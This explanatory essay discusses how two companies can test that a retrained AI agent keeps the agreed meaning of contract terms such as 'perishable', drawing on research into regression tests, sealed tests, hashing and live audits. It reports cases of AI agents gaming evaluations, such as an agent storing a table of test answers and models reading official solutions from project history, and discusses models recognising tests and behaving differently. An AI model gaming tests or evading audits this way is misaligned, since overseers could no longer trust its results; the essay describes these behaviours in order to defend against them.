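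When the bargain does change, the rest of it should stay as it was. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, measured how well agents manage this. One AI program turned a written specification into tests, and another revised the agent's instructions until it passed them. Rehan then changed the specification, for example by adding a rule on abusive customers, and had the second program update the agent using only tests of the new version. Tests of the old behaviour that should have survived stayed hidden until the end. The *regression score* is

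old tests that still pass after the update / old tests that should still pass

It averaged 97.2 per cent, so about three in every hundred behaviours that were meant to be preserved broke. That average covers only the 7 of 12 updates that succeeded. In the other five, the agent never passed all the tests it could see. The successful agents passed only 78 per cent of the hidden tests for the new version, so implementing the changed specification was harder than keeping the old behaviour. Like Yi and colleagues, Rehan changed the text around a model, not the model itself.

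If the grocer and the carrier add a category of chilled goods, they could calculate the same score on the cases the amendment doesn't change. The grocer could keep some of these cases as sealed tests so that the carrier can't adjust its agent to them.

### From a dispute to a test

Either company should be able to propose a case, but neither should be able to label, relabel or retire one alone. For the living lettuce, the process might run like this:

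1. The company that notices the problem saves the full delivery record, both agents' verdicts and the version of each agent.
2. One person from each company labels the delivery without seeing the other's answer.
3. If the two labels match, both companies sign. If they differ, the case enters the suite as "undecided" and goes to the expert.
4. Once the case has a label, the companies add a close neighbour, such as living lettuce whose tray has dried out, and check both against the labels they have already signed.
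5. They issue a new version of the suite and run it on the agent in service as well as on any update that is waiting.

Song also has at least two experts independently label a sample of cases, and if they keep disagreeing, the rule itself goes back for review. Likewise, if the companies' two reviewers keep disagreeing about plants, the companies should amend the clause instead of paying the expert to settle one plant at a time.

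The check in step 4 prevents a problem that Rehan ran into. A vague phrase such as "top customers" can lead to one test that requires the agent to ask what the phrase means and another that requires it to answer at once, so no agent can pass both. Two of the five failed updates had conflicting tests, and fixing one test often broke another. Yi and colleagues' system resolves some conflicts in favour of the more recent test. The companies shouldn't do this automatically, because a new example could then overturn an old promise without anyone noticing.

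Cases should rarely be retired. In Song's method, a case that records a past failure stays in the suite permanently unless a formal review updates or retires it, and nobody may drop a failing case just to let a release through. It makes sense to retire a case when the clause it tests no longer exists, but not just because the product it describes is no longer sold, since the case may still be the only one that rules out a rival reading. Song never reuses a retired rule's number, and doing the same with cases would ensure that "case 17" in an old email always refers to the same delivery.

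A suite that only grows becomes expensive to run. In Song's method, developers run 5 to 15 per cent of the cases after an ordinary edit, always including the safety cases, the cases tied to the rule they are changing, and the cases for previously fixed failures. They run the full set before a release. Developers should test a retrained model on every signed case, because any verdict may have changed.

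Once the carrier submits an update, the test suite should not change until the result is in. If the model fails on bread, the carrier can repair it, keep the old one or propose a new bargain, but it can't dispute the label while the update is being tested. Sometimes the developer of the underlying model withdraws the old version, so the carrier can't keep it. Song treats a forced replacement like any other release, with its own full test. The agreement should cover the case where an update fails and the old model is no longer available, perhaps by having a person classify the affected goods until a later version passes.

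### Storing the delivery itself

A signed case is useful only if future models can still read it. Suppose the carrier saved its examples as the features its old model used, which described goods by how long they keep. The new model needs the temperature at which they travel:

| Delivery | Saved record | What the new model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | keeps 3 days: perishable | travels at 2 °C |
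| Fresh bread | keeps 3 days: perishable | travels at room temperature |

The two saved records are identical, so nobody can tell from them which goods were kept cold in transit. As a result, the new model can't be tested on the case most likely to expose its mistake.

Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in financial reports. A company that keeps only weekly totals may later need figures for ten-day periods. A weekly total of 70 could mean 10 a day or 70 on Monday, so the agent can't calculate the daily values from it. The agent can add up the daily records again if they survive. Otherwise, it needs an approved method of estimation and has to disclose the uncertainty. An estimate may be acceptable in a report, but a test built on a guessed temperature would no longer describe the delivery that the companies labelled.

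Saved features can also make missing data look like a real value. Song ran a small program that allocates electricity across two data centres. Demand was 600 kilowatts, one centre had 400 available and the other's record was missing. A common programming shortcut read the missing record as zero, so the program reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts that might not have existed. It gave the same output when the second centre really had none. Similarly, "cooling failure: 0 minutes" could mean that the freezer worked throughout or that its sensor was off. Song therefore wants test data to keep the gaps, conflicts and errors of the original records.

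The companies should therefore store the original data, as it was before any model interpreted it. For a delivery, that includes the product's name and label, photographs, the packing date, the temperature log with its units and gaps, and the messages with their times. They should also store the verdict, the terms they were choosing between, the reason they gave and the version of the agreement in force. They can keep the old model's features too, but only as a record of how that model represented the case.

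A new model may need the record in another format. If its software takes temperatures in Fahrenheit, the freezer's reading of −8 °C has to be converted to 17.6 °F, and a mistake in the conversion would look like a regression in the model. The conversion program therefore needs a version number too, and both companies should be able to check the program.

A raw record contains only what somebody chose to measure. A log with one reading an hour can miss a ten-minute freezer failure, and if a future model classifies goods by humidity, today's records may not include it. Liu and colleagues distinguish "unknown", meaning the evidence is insufficient, from "not run", and count neither as a pass. If bread comes back "unknown", the carrier should record its next bread delivery in full, have both companies label it again, and keep the old case in the suite as proof of what they agreed.

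## How a retrained agent can pass the tests and depart from the intent

Suppose the carrier repairs its new model, which now passes every signed case, including bread. The grocer still can't conclude that the carrier's agent uses "perishable" as the companies meant it. The agent may have memorised the signed cases. It may handle each term correctly alone but go wrong when a delivery involves several. It may have learned a different concept that gives the same answers on every signed case. Or it may recognise a test and respond differently from how it would to a real delivery. All four can happen without any intent to deceive, although memorising cases and treating tests differently can also be deliberate.

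### Memorised cases

The simplest way for the carrier to teach its model the agreed meaning is to put the signed schedule in the training data. The model may then learn that the words "fresh bread" go with "perishable" without learning why. Even if nobody at the carrier cheated, the model would then pass the bread test but pay nothing when a pallet of bagels arrives late.

Fowler's critics feared that suppliers would store the right answers to the tests, and a coding agent has since done so without being asked. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write large programs and showed them only some of the tests. One task was to write a compiler that translates programs in the language C into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible tests through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked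 up the answers. The program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The selection software chose the table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. The carrier could make the same mistake by training twenty versions of its model and releasing the one that scores best on the signed suite. That procedure tends to select the version that has memorised most, even if nobody intended that.

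### Terms that work only separately

Zhao and colleagues designed SpecBench mainly to test combinations. Its 30 tasks range from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and a visible test suite that checks one feature at a time. Hidden tests then use the same features together, without adding any requirement that the specification lacks. A task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests on average. The gap between the two results is

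Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every agent scored near the maximum on the visible tests, so those scores hardly separated good programs from bad ones. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Anthropic's agent Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores under three ways of organising its attempts.

Gaps tended to be larger on bigger tasks, with size measured by the number of lines in a reference solution. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it would be a poor guide to the gap on any particular task. Models that scored better on a general-knowledge test had smaller gaps, though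 even the strongest models had some.

The most common fault appeared in a task to build a database. Agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and each piece passed its own tests. But a query that joined employees to departments and then grouped the result by a department column failed because the grouping code could not find columns that came from the join. One such program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones.

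The carrier's agent could fail in the same way. Suppose its classifier correctly labels frozen peas perishable if the freezer has been off for five hours, and its payment program correctly pays €600 for strawberries that arrive three hours late. But the payment program uses the classifier's label from loading, when the freezer was still working. If the peas thaw on the road and arrive three hours late, the carrier pays nothing. Even pairwise testing can miss this kind of fault.

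When Zhao and colleagues put more combinations in the visible suite, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points and several other gaps barely changed. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so its improvement amounts to about three tests. Adding combinations is still worthwhile for the grocer and the carrier, but they should check the result on combinations that the carrier hasn't seen.

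A suite can also leave out a whole kind of case. Anthropic's model Claude, under human supervision, wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passes a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but that suite checks only that valid programs run correctly. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that it accepted but should have rejected. Similarly, if every test delivery in the companies' suite has a complete and plausible record, the suite doesn't test how the agent handles a claim for a delivery that never took place.

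### Gaming and honest failure

Zhao and colleagues present the gap as a measure of *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. That label is too strong for most of what they found. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but can't get the parts to work together has the same gap as one that games the tests. Honest failure would also explain why the gap is larger on longer tasks and for weaker models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the faulty databases were not deliberate reward hacking, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The measure can also miss bad programs, since a program that fails every test in both suites has a gap of zero.

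Telling gaming from failure requires looking at how the agent got its result. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passes on five sets of tasks in this way. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent received credit without properly solving the task. An unearned pass counts as a *violation* only if the record contains evidence that there was a concrete way round the test, that the agent knowingly chose to use it, and that this was connected to the grade.

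In one violation, an agent that knew the first six characters of the correct answer invented a constant that made its output begin with them, then submitted the result. In another case, an agent wrote all seven tests that a task requested but put them in a new file, although the grading criteria required an existing one. The grader passed it anyway. The pass was unearned, but the fault lay in the task or its grader, and nothing suggested that the agent had exploited it.

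The results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, show how much the distinction matters:

| Model | Passed tasks examined | Violations | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 |

GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both had many unearned passes, but for different reasons. Only 2 of GPT-5.1 Codex's 31 showed evidence of exploitation, compared with 71 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. GPT-5.6 Sol often found the official solution in the project's stored history. Across all the models and task sets, 196 tasks had a violation and 117 had only other unearned passes, so more than a third of these tasks lacked evidence of gaming.

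The falls in the latest models are harder to interpret because Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to project histories or the internet, and the newest models passed fewer of the exploitable tasks. On the other four sets of tasks, the violation rate never exceeded 13 per cent. The verdicts came from language models, with only a small human check. Two of the researchers labelled 39 passes separately and agreed on 31, and the models' verdicts matched all 31.

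The grocer loses the same €400 whether the carrier's agent gamed the bread test or made an honest mistake, but the cause affects what the companies do next. After an honest mistake, they can add a case to the suite and repair the agent. If somebody built a table of answers to the test, the grocer also has reason to doubt the carrier's other test results.

### Equal scores, different concepts

An agent can also pass the tests without memorising them, by learning an unintended concept that happens to fit them. The warehouse's model, for example, took "perishable" to mean losing market value and charged extra for newspapers. Machine-learning researchers call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but differ in other ways. Nothing in such a process favours the model its developers wanted over the others.

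D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how common this was. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices in training. On the standard test, all 50 had an accuracy of about 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Two models typically disagreed on 16 per cent of the standard images, and on 51 per cent of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

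They found a similar pattern in ten models built to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more between the models on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic that bought such a camera could not have told from the standard test which model to use.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes how this can arise. Photographs of birds usually show natural surroundings, and photographs of cars usually show streets. A model can therefore label most of them correctly from the background alone, but it would then mislabel a bird in a street. Teney and colleagues trained models to rely on different features of the same data. Three of the models gave the same answers to most questions about a set of pictures while relying on different parts of each picture, and Teney and colleagues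 write that each had a "different understanding of the task". Similarly, because most perishable goods travel in refrigerated lorries, a model trained on delivery records could correctly label most goods as perishable or not from the type of lorry alone.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models that differed only in random seed. The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but were given no coordinates. Their final training losses, which measure how badly a model predicts its training data, were within 5 per cent of one another.

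Each model then learned to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new questions of this kind, the median model was right 89 per cent of the time. On questions that mixed cities from both groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Many models that failed on the mixed questions had done as well on the unmixed ones as the models that succeeded.

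Yang and Park also tested training a new model to imitate a good one, a safeguard that might appeal to the carrier. They trained a model that did badly on mixed questions to reproduce a better model's outputs on ordinary training text. The two then agreed slightly more often, but after learning the angle task the weaker model was still right on only about 7 per cent of mixed questions. Training it to copy the better model's internal representation raised this to about 28 per cent. If the same holds for deliveries, a new model could learn to imitate the old one's verdicts on last year's goods and still judge next year's goods differently from how the old one would.

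It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest models, since training one dozens of times to compare the results would be extremely expensive. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models never did, which suggests that scale helps. But predictions converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones, and less reliably for content words than for words such as "the" or "of". Many agreed terms, such as "perishable", are fairly rare content words.

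Models trained on the same instructions with different random seeds can also behave differently. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that changing the seed moderately changed models' scores for cognitive biases and changed their general-knowledge scores somewhat less. The carrier's update also brings new data and perhaps a new underlying model, so the grocer should expect at least as much variation from it.

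### Recognised tests

Test cases are often easy to recognize as tests. "Fresh bread, two hours late" is much tidier than a real delivery record, which includes photographs, a temperature log and half-finished messages from the driver. An agent that notices the difference could give the agreed answer in the test and a different one for a real delivery.

A retrained agent could pass the tests and depart from the intent without planning to. Suppose the signed cases in the training data are all short sentences, while the real deliveries are long records that the carrier's staff labelled by an older rule. The model could learn one rule for the short sentences and another for the long records. A more capable agent might also work out that it is being tested and change its answers to pass.

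Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that all 12 models they examined could tell tests from real use much better than chance. The newest model in each commercial family was the best at this. These results do not show whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1 per cent in how often they complied with requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that a safety claim should specify which aspect the tests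 measured. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give its assessment of a leading model because the model remarked too often that it was being tested.

The procedure for certifying terms in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* assumes that agents answer an audit as they would in ordinary work. The paper argues that, to cheat, an agent would have to recognise the audit, foresee how its answers affect what it may do later, keep up the deception throughout, and then change its behaviour. It calls this "likely beyond current architectures", but also lists audit evasion among the reasons two agents' meanings may diverge.

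That assumption was already too optimistic when Schoenegger and colleagues published it in February 2026. The first step, recognizing a test, is now well documented, and an agent that has learned to behave one way in tests and another in deliveries doesn't need the other steps. None of these studies shows a commercial agent changing the meaning of a contract term after an audit, but the grocer can't rule that out by giving the agent more of the same tests.

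### Which checks expose which problem

Both companies hold the signed suite, so either can train on it. Freezing it while the carrier repairs an update prevents the carrier from making the test easier, but it also gives the carrier a fixed target. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, argues from its experience of training coding agents that no fixed measure stays effective as models improve. The companies therefore need some checks that the carrier can't prepare for:

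| Check | Memorised cases | Terms that fail together | Different concept | Recognised tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed tests | yes | if a test combines them | if a test separates the readings | no |
| Reworded cases | often | no | no | only if they look like real records |
| Checks on steps | often | sometimes | rarely | sometimes |
| Audits of live deliveries | yes | if the combination occurs | if such goods turn up | yes |

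### Sealed tests and how they wear out

A *sealed test* is a case that the carrier does not see until its agent has to answer it. A third party, such as the expert, could write these tests and keep a stock of them. For example, the case "Bagels, two hours late" would expose a model that had memorised the bread example.

Labelling the sealed cases is difficult because both companies must agree on each label, and the carrier can't agree on a case it hasn't seen. The expert could label each case from the agreement and the signed schedule, and either company could challenge the label once the case is unsealed. As in SpecBench, a sealed test should follow from what the parties have already agreed, so it would be unfair to fail the carrier over living lettuce before anyone had ruled on it.

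Keeping the tests secret takes care. Luo and colleagues repaired one programming task by blocking the route through which an agent could read the official solution. Replaying the original commands confirmed that the route was closed. But the repair had left a readable copy of the withheld test elsewhere, and in one of seven new attempts an agent read the protected material. Because only new attempts revealed this, the expert should also have an agent look for ways to read the tests before relying on their secrecy.

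Using a sealed test also exposes it, because the expert has to send the delivery to the carrier's agent, and the carrier can save a copy. The expert could run the model on separate machines instead, but the carrier would then have to hand over a valuable model and pay for somewhere secure to run it.

The results can also reveal the labels. If the expert reports which answers were wrong, a single attempt reveals every label, because "perishable" has only two possible verdicts. If the expert reports only the total score on 50 cases, the carrier could change one answer at a time, see whether the score rises or falls, and know all 50 labels after 50 submissions. A bare "pass" or "fail" reveals much less, but an honest carrier also learns less about what to repair.

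An honest carrier also makes the tests less reliable, though more slowly than a dishonest one. If it keeps adjusting its model until the sealed set passes, it ends up choosing a model that suits those particular cases. The closest measurement comes from an earlier study in which agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. Zhao and colleagues compared how often the agents improved a simple speed measure with how often they improved the speed of real work. The difference grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Those agents saw their score at every step, so a sealed set that the carrier takes only a few times a year should stay useful for longer.

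The safest policy is to use each sealed case once and then move it to the open suite. If the carrier updates its model every month and the expert uses 59 new cases each time, the companies need 708 cases a year. At €20 to write and label each one, they would pay €14,160. This is reasonable when a single mistake about bread can cost €40,000 a year, but not for a small contract. The companies could spend less by reusing each case two or three times, reporting only a pass or a fail, and limiting how often the carrier may take the test.

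### Proving that nobody changed the tests

The carrier also has a reason to distrust sealed tests, because an expert who favoured the grocer could wait to see where the new model was weak and then write tests that target those weaknesses.

The expert can prevent this suspicion by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of the tests before the carrier submits its model. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. When the expert later reveals the tests, the carrier can recalculate the hash to check that they are the original ones. The carrier can also publish a hash of its model, so that the companies can check whether the model it put into service is the one that passed. Someone independent would have to calculate the hash of the model in service on the carrier's machines.

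If the test cases are short, the carrier could guess thousands of lines such as "fresh bread, 2 hours late, perishable", hash each one, and look for a match. To prevent this, the expert should add a different long random string to each case before hashing it, and reveal the string only when revealing the case. Hashing the cases separately also lets the expert reveal one and keep the others secret. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, uses a similar method to reveal selected records of what agents have done. It also treats a claim as unproven if only the agent's own word supports it, which would be a good rule for the carrier's reports of its own test results.

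Calculating hashes takes almost no compute, but the expert has to keep the random strings safe, because nobody can verify a case without its string. A matching hash proves that the tests existed in that form before the carrier submitted its model, but not that the tests stayed secret or that their labels are correct.

### Reworded cases and checks on steps

Rewording a test case is the easiest way to detect memorised wording. A model that has memorised "fresh bread, two hours late" may fail on "the loaves from this morning's bake reached the shop at noon instead of ten". Writing the case as a full delivery record, in the format the agent handles daily, also makes it harder for the agent to recognise as a test.

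A language model can produce hundreds of reworded versions of a test case, but a person has to check that each one still describes the same case. "Part-baked bread" sounds close to "fresh bread" but may keep for weeks. Rewording also doesn't reveal when a model has learned a different concept. The warehouse's model would give the agreed answer to any description of bread, because bread loses its market value within two weeks.

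The companies can also examine how the agent reached its answer, as Yi and colleagues did with their trace tests. In one set of runs from *The Verification Horizon*, the agent passed 60 per cent of the time overall, but 72 per cent of the time when it had retrieved an existing solution. The final results alone would not have shown which passes came from retrieval. The team then removed tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and monitored the agent's steps during training. Across three sets of programming tasks, the share that the agent solved by hacking fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share it solved properly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The team made both changes together, so monitoring accounts for only part of the improvement.

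A record of steps can show that the carrier's agent looked up a stored answer or never opened the temperature log. It is less useful for finding out why a model calls bread non-perishable, because that judgement happens inside the network, and the reason the model writes down may not be the one that determined its answer.

The carrier would also have to share records that may contain other customers' data. Someone would then have to review them, and reviewers make mistakes. When Luo and colleagues had a second model challenge the first one's verdicts, the outcome changed in 7.9 per cent of cases.

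### Auditing live deliveries

The best protection against an agent that recognises tests is to check its ordinary work. The agent classifies each delivery as usual, and people then review a random sample of its verdicts. Because the sample is drawn afterwards, the agent has no test to recognise when it answers. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest random audit times and withheld test events as safeguards that more capable agents might make necessary, but the grocer and the carrier should use them from the start.

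Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 59 deliveries a month. Bread makes up 4 per cent of deliveries, so the sample has about a 91 per cent chance of including some, and reviewers will probably detect a model that misclassifies all bread in the first month. The sample will usually miss rare goods such as living lettuce, so sealed tests are better for those, provided somebody has thought to include them.

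If one person from each company spends five minutes on each delivery, the audit takes about ten hours of work a month. According to *The Verification Horizon*, expert review captures what people want and is hard to game, but can't cover everything. The audit also catches a mistake only after the grocer has lost money. If 100 bread deliveries a year arrive two hours late, a month of missed penalties comes to about €3,300. The agreement should therefore require the carrier to recalculate earlier payments when an audit finds a mistake, and the companies should still run sealed tests before an update goes into service.

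The companies could test the agent on rare goods by adding a few invented orders to the carrier's normal ones. An invented order for living lettuce would reach the agent in the same form as any other order. But the agent might book a lorry for it or pay a real penalty, so staff at both companies would need a list of the invented orders and a way to cancel them in time.
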